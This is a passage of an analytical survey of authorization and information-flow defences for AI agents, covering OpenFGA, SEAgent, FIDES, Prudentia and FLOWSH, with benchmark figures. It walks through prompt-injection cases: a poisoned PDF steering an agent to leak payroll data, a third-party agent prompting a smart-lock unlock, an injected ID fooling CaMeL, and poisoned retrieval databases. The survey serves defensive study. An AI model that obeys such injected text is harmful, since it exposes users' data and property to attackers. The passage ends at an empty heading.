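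Zanzibar addresses the problem with a token called a zookie, which encodes a timestamp. When Dana saves the file, the application gets a zookie and stores it with the new version. Later checks on that version include the zookie, and Zanzibar must answer them using permissions at least as recent as the timestamp. Omar's removal came before the save, so those checks will reflect it. Fetching recent permissions can require a slow trip to another region, but a nearby server can usually answer checks with zookies more than 10 seconds old, which are about 100 times as common as checks with newer ones.

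A check that uses the file's zookie may miss changes made after the save. If Dana later removed Omar from the group, an agent that had already read the file might still pass a check and email him the summary. The application could prevent this by using the zookie that Zanzibar returns for the removal, but the component that sends the email would need that zookie.

According to OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes*, OpenFGA has no equivalent token yet. Its cache is off by default, so every check reads the database. With the cache on, checks may use old answers unless the application requests the slower, stricter mode. OpenFGA suggests using the stricter mode only for documents that have changed recently, but its sample code has the two branches swapped and uses the cache for those documents instead. Even a corrected version could miss Omar's removal, because a change to a group doesn't necessarily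 update the document's modification date. SpiceDB, another engine based on Zanzibar's design, does have such tokens, which its maker AuthZed calls ZedTokens.

On the hosted service Auth0 FGA, a deleted tuple can keep affecting answers for up to 20 seconds, because the service has two layers of cache that each last 10 seconds. The stricter mode skips both, but delays in copying data between regions can still affect it.

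An agent can do more in 20 seconds than a person can. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated an agent that makes 100 calls a second with a credential that lasts 60 seconds. The agent made 6,000 unauthorised calls after losing its permission, but only 50 when the credential needed renewal after every 50 calls. These numbers follow almost directly from the settings, and an office assistant is unlikely to make 100 calls a second. Still, unlike a time limit, a call limit caps the number of unauthorised calls however fast the agent works. OpenFGA's call count could serve the same purpose if the application checked the user's current permissions before renewing the count.

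The timing of the check matters too. Tallam distinguishes between checking at the start of a workflow, at each access to data and before delivering the result. If Omar lost access after the agent read the file but before it sent the email, only a check before delivery would catch the change. If the person using the agent loses access, deleting the tuple doesn't remove the salary figures already in the model's conversation.

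Tallam describes a related failure in a commercial AI platform. When the platform failed to tie a user's session to a particular workspace, it silently gave the session wider access. The developers fixed this by making the platform refuse the request instead.

### Behaviour and closeness in the graph

*Using Graph Context to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), from the graph database vendor TigerGraph, proposes basing access decisions on "behavioral history, context, and relational proximity" as well as recorded permissions. Proximity means how closely the graph connects the agent to the data. One sample policy allows an agent to retrieve data only if the agent belongs to a project team that is working with the data's owner. OpenFGA could also express this policy, which is an ordinary rule about relations, but using past behaviour is a bigger departure from that kind of rule.

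TigerGraph illustrates the idea with an agent that helps hospital clinicians look up treatment guidelines. One day the agent requests a large set of patient records, and the system blocks it for three reasons:

- The agent has never accessed sensitive patient data before.
- It has no connection to a team that may handle those records.
- Its request skipped the usual approval steps.

The post labels this a "real-world example" but doesn't name a hospital or report any test. The scenario doesn't show much benefit from behavioural signals either. OpenFGA would refuse the request for the second reason alone, because no path leads from the agent to the records. A rule requiring approval would cover the third. Only the first reason depends on the agent's usual behaviour, and it is weak evidence by itself, because an agent's first use of any legitimate permission would also look unusual.

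The case for behavioural signals is stronger when the agent has all the permissions it needs, as in request C. If Dana's agent has sent hundreds of emails but has never written to an outside address just after opening that file, that is a good reason to pause. Somebody who steals Dana's credentials will have her permissions but probably won't behave like her. Unusual behaviour could also reveal an attack that nobody thought to write a rule against.

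But refusals based on behaviour are hard to predict. Dana's agent might be refused the first time she prepares the annual pay review, or a request allowed on Monday might be refused on Tuesday because the history has changed. Closeness can also mislead. Dana may share a dozen projects with someone in marketing who isn't allowed to see salaries, while a new auditor who is allowed to see them has almost no connections. The supplier who sent the malicious PDF could be one of Dana's most frequent contacts.

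TigerGraph gives no error rate, and even a low one could be a problem. If a company's agents made 10,000 calls a day and the system wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms a month. If there were only one real attack a month, staff would probably stop reading the alerts.

The harm from a mistake depends on what the signal can do. If it can only send a call to a person for review, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. TigerGraph suggests that context could also relax the fixed rules. An agent could then gain access to the payroll file because it seemed close enough, and an administrator could no longer read the tuples to find out who may view the file.

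## SEAgent: labels on agents and tools, and rules on paths between them

SEAgent, a research system that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, takes into account what happened earlier in a run, such as Dana's agent opening the supplier's PDF before writing to Omar. A check on the permission graph can't reflect this history. SEAgent builds an execution graph during each run and uses labels on the agents, tools and databases involved. It refuses a call when the path leading to that call has a combination of labels that its rules forbid. This is a form of mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets the rules and the agents can't change them.

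### The labels

| What has the label | Attribute | Values | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | Object | LOCAL, EXTERNAL, PHYSICAL | acts on the local machine, an outside service or hardware |
| Tool | Action | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE | retrieves information, changes something, or triggers something such as a payment |
| Tool | Sensitivity | LOW, MODERATE, HIGH | how much harm the operation could do |
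| Tool | Privacy | GENERAL, PERSONAL | whether the output may contain private information |
| Tool | Integrity | TRUSTED, UNFILTERED | whether the output may contain malicious text |
| Agent | Integrity | TRUSTED, UNFILTERED | whether the agent comes from a verified source |
| Database | Integrity | TRUSTED, UNFILTERED | whether someone has verified the content |
| Database | Privacy | GENERAL, PERSONAL | whether the content is private |

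The databases are collections of text that an agent searches for passages relevant to its task, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

In one set of labels from the paper, the tool that reads Gmail messages is labeled EXTERNAL, READ, HIGH, PERSONAL and UNFILTERED. Its sensitivity is HIGH because the labeling instructions count access to private data as a serious harm, even though reading an email changes nothing. The tool that sends Gmail messages is labeled EXTERNAL, EXECUTE, MODERATE, GENERAL and TRUSTED.

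Labels keep the number of rules small. SEAgent's version of AgentDojo has 74 tools, which makes over 5,000 ordered pairs, far too many to write a rule for each. Ji and colleagues based their rule syntax on SELinux, an access control system for Linux. According to *Policy Description Language for Authorization using Logic-Based Programming* (2026), even SELinux's simplified default policy has nearly 40,000 lines, and their combined effect is hard to judge. SEAgent's tests used only four rules. A developer who adds a tool has to label it but can leave the rules unchanged.

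### How the graph grows

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent that handles text messages to read a new one. The message contains an instruction to have another agent uninstall Slack. SEAgent would build the graph like this:

1. The graph starts with the user, the messaging agent and an edge from one to the other.
2. The messaging agent calls its reading tool. SEAgent adds a node for this call, records the arguments and draws an edge from the agent to the call.
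3. The tool returns the message, so SEAgent draws an edge back to the agent.
4. The messaging agent passes the instruction to the settings agent, which adds another edge.
5. The settings agent asks to run `Uninstall_App` on Slack. SEAgent adds a node for the call and checks the rules before the tool runs.
6. A rule blocks the call, so no edge leads back from it.

Retrieving a passage from a database adds an edge from the database to the agent.

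SEAgent starts a new graph for each round, which lasts from a user's request until the agents stop making calls. Otherwise, a web search in the morning would count as an influence on everything Dana's agent did that afternoon. SEAgent also clears the conversation, because a malicious search result left in it could affect the next round without appearing in the new graph. If the user refers to something from an earlier round, a separate language model picks the relevant items from a list of earlier requests and tool results. SEAgent copies those items into the new conversation and adds an edge to the graph from each item's source to the agent.

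This avoids the problem in AgentCore, where a new session can begin with an old conversation and no record of what went into it. But SEAgent restores only the last step of an item's history. Suppose Dana's agent also has a calculator, which the paper labels LOCAL, EXECUTE, LOW, GENERAL and TRUSTED. The agent reads the payroll file, adds up the salaries and, in the next round, emails the total to a supplier. If the memory model picks only the calculator's result, the new graph will have an edge from the calculator but none from `read_file`, so no rule can connect the total to the payroll file.

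### Goal, path and rule

Each rule has three lines. This one is meant to stop an agent from emailing stolen data:

| Line | Content | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | `deny` | Block the call |
| Path | `tool:$A -> * -> tool:send_email` | Information may have gone from some tool, called A, to the email tool |
| Rule | `A.privacy=="PERSONAL" AND A.sensitivity=="HIGH"` | Tool A has both of these labels |

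The `*` is a wildcard, and in the simplest case it stands for the agent between the two tools. The goal can also be `allow` or `ask`. All four of the rules that Ji and colleagues tested deny the call:

| Purpose | The path starts at | The path ends at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop indirect prompt injection | an EXTERNAL tool with UNFILTERED output | a WRITE or EXECUTE tool of MODERATE or HIGH sensitivity |
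| Stop theft of data by email | a HIGH sensitivity tool with PERSONAL output | `send_email` |
| Stop database poisoning | an UNFILTERED database | any tool above LOW sensitivity |
| Stop unverified agents | an UNFILTERED agent | any tool above LOW sensitivity |

The engine checks the rules from most to least specific and applies the first that matches. If none matches, it allows the call, whereas Cedar would refuse it. SEAgent will therefore allow a harmful call that nobody anticipated, or a call to a mislabeled dangerous tool.

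SEAgent's rules also cannot distinguish between users. The graph includes the user, but the paths in the rules can include only agents, tools and databases. A rule cannot let Dana open the payroll file while blocking someone in marketing, so the file system or a permission graph would still have to enforce that restriction.

### The browser agent and the front door

Ji and colleagues demonstrated a confused deputy attack on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework for running several agents together. A user installs a third-party web browser app that includes a search agent. The search agent has hidden instructions to ask the smart lock agent to unlock the front door before each search. It has no access to the lock itself, but whenever the user searches, it broadcasts the unlock request to all the other agents, and the smart lock agent calls `UnlockDoor`.

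In SEAgent, the browser's agent has the label UNFILTERED because nobody has verified it, and `UnlockDoor` has the label HIGH sensitivity. The path from the browser's agent through the smart lock agent to `UnlockDoor` matches the fourth rule, so SEAgent blocks the call and warns the user. A check of only the smart lock agent's permissions would have allowed the call, because that agent is trusted and opening the door is its job.

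Which paths a rule covers depends on how many nodes the wildcard `*` can match. The paper's pseudocode compares a rule only with paths of the same length, so `*` would stand for exactly one node. The fourth rule would then miss an unverified agent that called the lock directly or through two trusted agents. But the paper's description of the rule covers direct calls, so the software presumably lets `*` match any number of nodes.

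The rule could also block a lot of legitimate work in a system where agents broadcast their messages. Each message from the browser's agent would add an edge to every other agent. None of them could then use a tool above LOW sensitivity for the rest of the round, even if the message was harmless.

Ji and colleagues also tricked an agent protected by CaMeL into giving an attacker access to a front door. CaMeL is a defence in which one model plans the calls from the user's request alone and another reads the untrusted text. The homeowner asks the agent to grant access to their daughter, whose ID is in a recent message. The attacker adds text with a different ID, and the agent makes exactly the planned calls but gives the attacker access. A path rule could block this, because unfiltered text leads to a highly sensitive tool. It would also block the request when the message was genuine, because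 the path would be the same.

### Attack results

The paper mainly compares SEAgent with an undefended agent and with the system from *IsolateGPT* (2024), which isolates third-party apps from one another. In IsolateGPT, a central model called the hub plans which tools to use. Each tool runs in its own "spoke" with a separate model, and the system flags a spoke that tries to use a tool outside the plan.

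These are the attack success rates on AgentDojo:

| Domain | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 51.39% | 2.08% | 0% |
| Slack | 84.13% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel | 10.42% | 1.67% | 0% |
| Workspace | 26.46% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |

SEAgent's labels make the zeros less surprising. In this benchmark, the tool that reads received emails is EXTERNAL and UNFILTERED, and the one that creates calendar events is WRITE and MODERATE. So the first rule would stop an agent from reading an invitation and then adding the meeting to the calendar, even if nobody had tampered with the invitation. Ji and colleagues report no utility figures for AgentDojo, so their results don't show how many legitimate tasks an agent could still finish.

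They also used InjecAgent, a benchmark with 80 tools, and extended it to cover database poisoning, where the attacker plants instructions in text the agent will retrieve. Each range below covers three categories of harm or data.

| Attack | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful action, through a tool's output | 7.19–21.76% | 0% | 0% |
| Theft of private data, through a tool's output | 43.32–46.08% | 0% | 0% |
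| Harmful action, through a poisoned database | 49.67–80.00% | 42.98–54.55% at the hub, 3.27–5.88% at a spoke | 0% |

IsolateGPT fails when the poisoned text reaches the hub, because the hub writes the plan that the spokes have to follow. The smaller failures come from temporary spokes that handle intermediate steps, which IsolateGPT doesn't check properly. SEAgent's rules block the harmful call even after the attack has fooled the model. In the poisoned-database tests for physical harm, the rules activated in 78.82% of cases, close to the undefended agent's 80% failure rate.

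### The cost to ordinary work

Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on API-Bank, a benchmark of 214 tasks and 52 tools. They merged each multi-turn conversation into a single request and switched off SEAgent's memory. Correctness is the share of tool calls and arguments that match the expected answer, and a false positive is a harmless task that the system flags as an attack.

| Tools needed | Correctness: no defence | Correctness: IsolateGPT | Correctness: SEAgent | False positives: IsolateGPT | False positives: SEAgent |
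| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% | 5.26% | 0% |
| 2 | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% | 18.31% | 0% |
| 3 or more | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% | 5.88% | 5.13% |

SEAgent does much better than IsolateGPT here. The differences between SEAgent and the undefended agent are probably mostly due to chance. A system that can only block calls shouldn't make an agent more accurate, and SEAgent didn't wrongly block any calls, so wrongful blocking can't explain the drop on two-tool tasks.

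SEAgent had two false positives. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. The Wikipedia tool was labeled UNFILTERED, so the first rule blocked the second call. The paper recommends labeling Wikipedia as TRUSTED in a real deployment. This would prevent these false positives, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, and under the paper's own labeling instructions, content from public channels should be UNFILTERED.

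API-Bank is also an easy test for these rules because the first rule applies only after the agent has used an EXTERNAL tool, and most of API-Bank's tools, even its search engine, are labeled LOCAL. An assistant that mostly works with email and web pages would trigger that rule far more often.

In a second test, SEAgent's memory was on and the conversations kept their original turns. Average correctness was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for the undefended agent, but on two-tool tasks it fell from 74.39% to 50%. Ji and colleagues left out the false positive rate because the earlier turns could already have triggered a rule.

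The paper's multi-agent benchmark can't show how much the rules hurt performance, because the researchers ran it without labeling or enforcement. The benchmark comes from AWS and has 30 travel tasks and 30 mortgage tasks. A language model simulates the tools, and their descriptions were too thin to label. SEAgent's overall success rate was 74.24% on travel and 63.11% on mortgages, compared with 71.97% and 52.46% for agents without it. It also used at least 32% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. These gains come from the way SEAgent manages memory. The rule engine added less than 6 milliseconds on average.

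### Who writes the labels

Ideally, a tool's developers would label it, since they know what it does. For the benchmarks, Ji and colleagues had a language model write the labels and people correct them. To test this approach, they had OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators independently label InjecAgent's 80 tools from their descriptions.

They report the results as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

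κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Attribute | Kappa |
| --- | --- |
| All five together | 0.95 |
| Object | 1.00 |
| Integrity | 0.92 |
| Action | 0.89 |
| Privacy | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity | 0.77 |

The overall figure of 95% measures agreement with the human annotators, who can be wrong too, so it is not an accuracy. Agreement was lowest on sensitivity, which appears in all four rules. For example, the model rated a tool that opens web pages LOW, while the annotators rated it MODERATE because it could lead a user to a phishing site. With the model's label, the rules would never block that tool.

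A general-purpose tool may have no correct label. InjecAgent includes one that runs terminal commands, which could print a list of files or the entire payroll. The model labeled the tool's output PERSONAL, but the annotators chose GENERAL, and the tests used the annotators' labels. Under the published rules, an agent could read the payroll file through that terminal and email it anywhere. The email rule wouldn't match because the output is labeled GENERAL, and the first rule wouldn't match because the terminal is labeled LOCAL.

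Tool makers can also publish their own labels, for example as Model Context Protocol annotations, but someone still has to decide whether to trust those labels.

### Dana's requests under the published rules

Suppose `read_file` is labelled PERSONAL and HIGH, the labels that Ji and colleagues gave AgentDojo's tool for opening a file by its ID. In all three of Dana's requests, a path leads from `read_file` through the agent to `send_email`. The email rule blocks all three, including request A, because it doesn't check the recipient. It would also stop Dana's agent from sending Omar the staff handbook, because the tool has the same labels whichever file it opens.

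The company could label `read_file` GENERAL, but then the email rule would never protect the payroll file. It could also build a separate tool for confidential files. That would work for two or three kinds of data, but for more than that, it would be simpler to label the files themselves, as FIDES and FLOWSH do.

SEAgent's rules can also refer to arguments, though the paper's tests didn't rely on this because an attacker may control them. The company could use arguments to write an exception for Omar:

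```
Goal allow
Path tool:$F -> agent:$D -> tool:$M
Rule F.args.path.match("^payroll[.]xlsx$")
     AND M.args.to.match("^omar@company[.]example$")
```

This path has no wildcard, so the engine checks it before the published rules. It allows A, as intended, but it also allows B, because the engine stops at the first match and never reaches the rule about external text. In Cedar, a matching `forbid` rule would still block B. It would be safer to rewrite the email rule so that it denies the call only if the file is the payroll file and the recipient isn't Omar.

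The table assumes that `read_file` is LOCAL, `open_attachment` is EXTERNAL and UNFILTERED, and `send_email` is EXECUTE and MODERATE.

| Setup | A (to Omar) | B (to Omar, after the PDF) | C (to an outside address, after the PDF) | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published rules, `read_file` PERSONAL and HIGH | deny | deny | deny | blocks email after the agent reads any file |
| Published rules, `read_file` GENERAL | allow | deny | deny | payroll data can leave if the agent hasn't opened an attachment |
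| First setup, plus the exception for Omar | allow | allow | deny | the PDF no longer matters for email to Omar |
| Email rule rewritten for the payroll file and Omar | allow | deny | deny | misses copies of the file under other names |

In the second and fourth setups, only the first rule stops B, and it also blocks every email that Dana's agent tries to send after opening an attachment in the same round. If the company changed that rule's goal to `ask`, SEAgent would show Dana the path and let her block the call, allow it once or always allow the pattern. The last option adds a permanent `allow` rule for that path. If the new rule didn't also restrict the recipient, choosing that option for B could let C through later.

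### Fixed labels

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that SEAgent can't change a label during a run and suggest that future versions could infer labels from what has happened so far. They argue that fixed labels make decisions predictable and easy to audit, which matters most in safety-critical systems. An administrator can read the four rules and the label table and work out what SEAgent will do. That would be much harder if Wikipedia's label depended on the article or on a model's classification of it.

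*AgentBouncer* (November 2026), a paper on agents that write software, argues that rules fixed in advance are often too loose, too tight or both, because the tasks vary so much. In its main example, a static policy blocks seven harmless calls, including ones that run Python scripts and edit source files. In the same example, an attacker publishes a tool called `validate_patch`, which does the advertised validation but also deletes a file. This attack would also get around SEAgent's labels, which would describe only the advertised function because SEAgent assumes that tools come from a trusted source. AgentBouncer instead monitors the requests that a running tool makes to the operating system. It blocked only the deletion, and the agent still finished its task.

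## FIDES and FLOWSH: labels that follow the data

SEAgent gives `read_file` the same label whether the agent opens the payroll file or the staff handbook. Information-flow control instead labels each file or message the agent reads, carries those labels over to anything derived from it, and checks them before the agent sends data out or takes an action. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, does this for ordinary tool calls. FLOWSH, from November 2026, extends it to shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict from their text.

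### Labels and joins

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), where U means an outsider could have written the data. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read it.

When the agent derives something from several sources, the system combines their labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔. The result is trusted only if every source is trusted, and its readers are the people who may read every source:

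```
T ⊔ U = U
{Dana, Omar} ⊔ {all staff} = {Dana, Omar} ∩ {all staff} = {Dana, Omar}
```

A summary of the payroll file and the staff handbook therefore has the same two readers as the payroll file. This avoids the OpenFGA mistake of accepting anyone who may read just one of the sources.

The labels form a lattice, meaning they are partially ordered and any two have a join. The notation ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁, and the join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. U is more restrictive than T because untrusted data may influence fewer actions. A set of readers is more restrictive than any larger set that contains it. Some labels can't be ranked. If Dana and Omar may read one file, and Dana and an auditor may read another, neither file's label is more restrictive than the other, and their join is {Dana}.

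In Dana's office, the labels would be:

| Data | Integrity | Readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dana's instructions | T | everyone |
| Payroll file | T | Dana, Omar |
| Supplier's PDF | U | everyone |
| Message in request A | T | Dana, Omar |
| Message in requests B and C | U | Dana, Omar |

Costa and colleagues define two rules. The integrity rule allows a consequential action only if everything that influenced it is trusted. The confidentiality rule allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is in the data's set of allowed readers. A company can apply either rule alone, require both, or accept a call that satisfies at least one.

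| Rule | A (to Omar) | B (to Omar, after the PDF) | C (to an outside address, after the PDF) | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity | allow | deny | deny | payroll data can go anywhere if the agent has read nothing untrusted |
| Confidentiality | allow | allow | deny | the PDF can influence what Omar receives |
| Either | allow | allow | deny | has both of the drawbacks above |
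| Both | allow | deny | deny | blocks the most legitimate work |

Request C fails both rules, so all four options stop it. Request B fails the integrity rule but satisfies the confidentiality rule, because Omar may read everything in the message.

The "either" option lets Dana deliberately send payroll data to a new outside accountant. If nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, Costa and colleagues assume the disclosure is intentional. Security researchers call this robust declassification. It stops an attacker from causing a leak, but the model can still pick the wrong address by itself.

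The right rule also depends on the tool. In their tests, Costa and colleagues used the "either" option for `send_email` and the integrity rule for `send_money`. They treated a message with an untrusted link as a breach of confidentiality, because a link can carry data to an attacker's website.

### One PDF taints the whole conversation

Anything in the conversation may have influenced the model's response, so the cautious approach gives the response the join of every label in the conversation. Once Dana's agent has read the PDF, all its later calls are untrusted, even if Dana has moved on to an unrelated task. Joins only add restrictions, so this "taint" lasts until the conversation ends.

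When Costa and colleagues added labels and rules to a basic agent using GPT-4o, it completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on AgentDojo's banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20% on the Slack tasks.

FIDES reduces the problem by keeping restricted data out of the conversation. If any part of a tool's result has a more restrictive label than the conversation's current one, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, the model might see an email's sender and date, but `#read_emails_0.body` in place of the text.

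Suppose Dana asks her agent to summarise the supplier's PDF for Omar:

1. The agent calls `open_attachment`. FIDES stores the text in a variable and returns its name.
2. The agent asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in another variable, also labeled U.
3. The agent calls `send_email` with Omar's address and the name of the summary variable.
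4. FIDES checks the rules, replaces the name with the actual summary and sends the email.

The model that chose the tool and the recipient never read the PDF, so both choices are trusted, but the body of the email isn't. A rule can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted body. Hidden instructions in the PDF could still corrupt the summary, but they couldn't change who receives it.

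This also changes the result for request B. If Dana wants only a payroll summary, the agent can write it while the PDF stays hidden, so the email satisfies even the integrity rule.

FIDES and CaMeL both use two models, following Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets its main model open a variable, but doing so taints the conversation.

### Questions with limited answers

Some tasks can't go ahead until the agent knows what a document contains. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one requests a meeting. The agent has to find out whether there is a request, but it doesn't need to read the emails.

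FIDES lets the agent put a question to the second model and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list of options. It then adds the type of the answer to the label. These types have an order too, based on how much information they can carry:

```
yes/no ⊑ fixed list ⊑ free text
```

A company can allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer to influence an action while still blocking untrusted free text. An attacker who wrote one of the emails could make the answer wrong, but couldn't use it to supply an email address. This protection weakens if the agent asks many questions, because enough yes-or-no answers can encode any text. The AgentDojo tests didn't include the restricted answers, so they don't show how well this protection works.

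### The formal guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take a particular sequence of tool calls, and let g be its combined effect on the stored data. Write d₁ =ₗ d₂ when two versions of that data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy then requires:

```
if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)
```

In other words, if the agent makes the same calls, changing the salaries can't change anything that the public can see.

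But the salaries can affect which calls the agent makes. Suppose the agent drafts a note to a supplier, checks the payroll total, and sends the note only if the total is below a limit. The note contains no payroll data, but its arrival reveals something about the total. A stronger property, non-interference, would rule this out. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because it would essentially ban any publicly visible action after the agent had used a tool that could read secrets.

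The proof also treats the model as deterministic and ignores side channels such as timing. The guarantee depends on correct labels, as it does in any system of this kind.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with an AgentDojo attack that tells the model exactly which tools to call. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes with the rules on, but the researchers inspected them and found that they were calls the rules had blocked or actions the rules permitted.

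The labels in this test were unrealistically good because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

The cost in completed tasks was considerable, even with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model than GPT-4o:

| Domain | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
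| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

The paper highlights that FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent with rules, and 8 points more with GPT-4o. But FIDES with o1 completed about 23 points fewer than the agent without rules.

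Many of the failures were intentional. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to see some data before choosing its next call. In some banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions inside, which is also what an attacker wants it to do.

Microsoft has since released FIDES in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Microsoft's documentation describes the feature as experimental.

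### Planning with the labels in view

The model in FIDES doesn't know the rules. It may open a variable it doesn't need, taint the conversation, and find several steps later that it can't finish the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built a system called Prudentia on top of FIDES to prevent this. It makes three changes:

- **Visible rules:** each tool's description includes the rule that applies to it, and the model keeps track of the conversation's label.
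- **A plan before opening a variable:** the model has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.
- **Endorsement:** the model can ask the user to vouch for a document, which FIDES then relabels as trusted.

Endorsement can save a lot of interruptions. If an email contains ten tasks that each need a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But that one decision is riskier. If the supplier's PDF contains invisible text, Dana might endorse the invoice she can see and unknowingly mark the hidden instructions as trusted too. The other two changes carry less risk, because FIDES still enforces the rules when the model plans badly.

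Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison is unfair to systems like FIDES. On a benchmark, an undefended agent can send emails and move money without asking anyone, whereas many real products ask the user first. They therefore propose two measures of autonomy. The "human-in-the-loop load" is the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks that the agent completes. TCR@k is the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each:

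```
TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks)
```

These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5. The basic agent without labels needs approval for every consequential call, while the others need it only when a call breaks a rule.

| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with no approvals (TCR@0) | Total approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
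| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks with no approvals as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. But the benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed more approvals than FIDES (23.8 compared with 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without any (42.5% compared with 50.3%). On the workspace tasks with GPT-4o, Prudentia also cost more to run, averaging 3.9 cents per task, compared with 1.7 cents for FIDES and 1.0 cent for the basic agent with labels.

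Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, and no attacks succeeded. But WASP's legitimate tasks are upvoting a post or adding a comment, which the agent can do without reading anything untrusted.

### Approval fatigue

Counting approvals makes sense only if asking for them has a real downside, and there is good evidence that people stop paying attention to the requests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These figures alone don't prove much, because most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands.

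An experiment described in the later post is more convincing. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that doesn't easily explain the decline within a session.

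Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most approval prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans since August 2026, so an agent that asks about every consequential call is a less typical baseline now than when Kolluri and colleagues wrote their paper. A classifier can still miss an attack that a label check would have stopped.

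Users might also pay more attention to each prompt if they saw fewer of them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though that may be because the plans have more wrong with them.

### Why a shell command is different

A shell runs text commands, and one command can start any number of other programs. If Dana's agent asks to run `python report.py`, the text doesn't show whether the script will read the payroll file or contact an outside server. The command `curl URL | bash` downloads a script and runs it immediately, so the instructions aren't on the computer yet when the agent makes the request. A gateway like AgentCore's could check the text of either command, but that would reveal little about the command's effects.

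*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by watching what a command does and withholding its effects until the labels have been checked. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to find related research and compare it with a confidential design. One of the PDFs contains an instruction to install a package called `acme-compare`, which would send the design to an attacker. A sandbox with fixed lists of allowed files and websites would either get in the way of the research or let the package run. FLOWSH lets the research go ahead and asks the user only about installing and running the package.

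Each command goes through these steps:

1. FLOWSH starts with the label of the agent's conversation and runs the command in a sandbox, where it can reach only monitored files and network connections.
2. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records every file that the command opens. FLOWSH joins the labels of those files to the command's label.
3. A proxy does the same for each server that the command contacts. Before forwarding a request, it checks whether the rules allow data with the current label to go there. If they don't, it holds the request back, because nobody can recall data that has already left.
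4. Changes to files go into a temporary layer, so the real files stay as they were.
5. When the command finishes, FLOWSH checks those changes against the final label. It applies them if the rules allow it and otherwise asks the user to accept or reject them all together.
6. FLOWSH labels the command's output and stores the label with every file it changed.

The final label of a command is:

```
label of the command = label of the conversation
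                     ⊔ labels of the arguments
                     ⊔ labels of all files it opened
                     ⊔ labels of all servers it contacted
```

Some of the AgentCore and SEAgent rules missed copies of the payroll file under other names. Storing labels with the files fixes this. If Dana's agent copies `payroll.xlsx` to `lunch.xlsx`, the copy gets the same permitted readers and keeps them when she starts a new session the next day. Commands in the sandbox can't alter these labels.

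FLOWSH is cautious in ways that can cause unnecessary refusals. It treats opening a file as reading all of it. If a command writes a harmless note and then opens the payroll file, the note gets the payroll label, because FLOWSH doesn't track the order of reads and writes. It also uses one label for everything on a server, so it can't distinguish a trusted colleague's code on GitHub from a stranger's.

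### The FLOWSH tests

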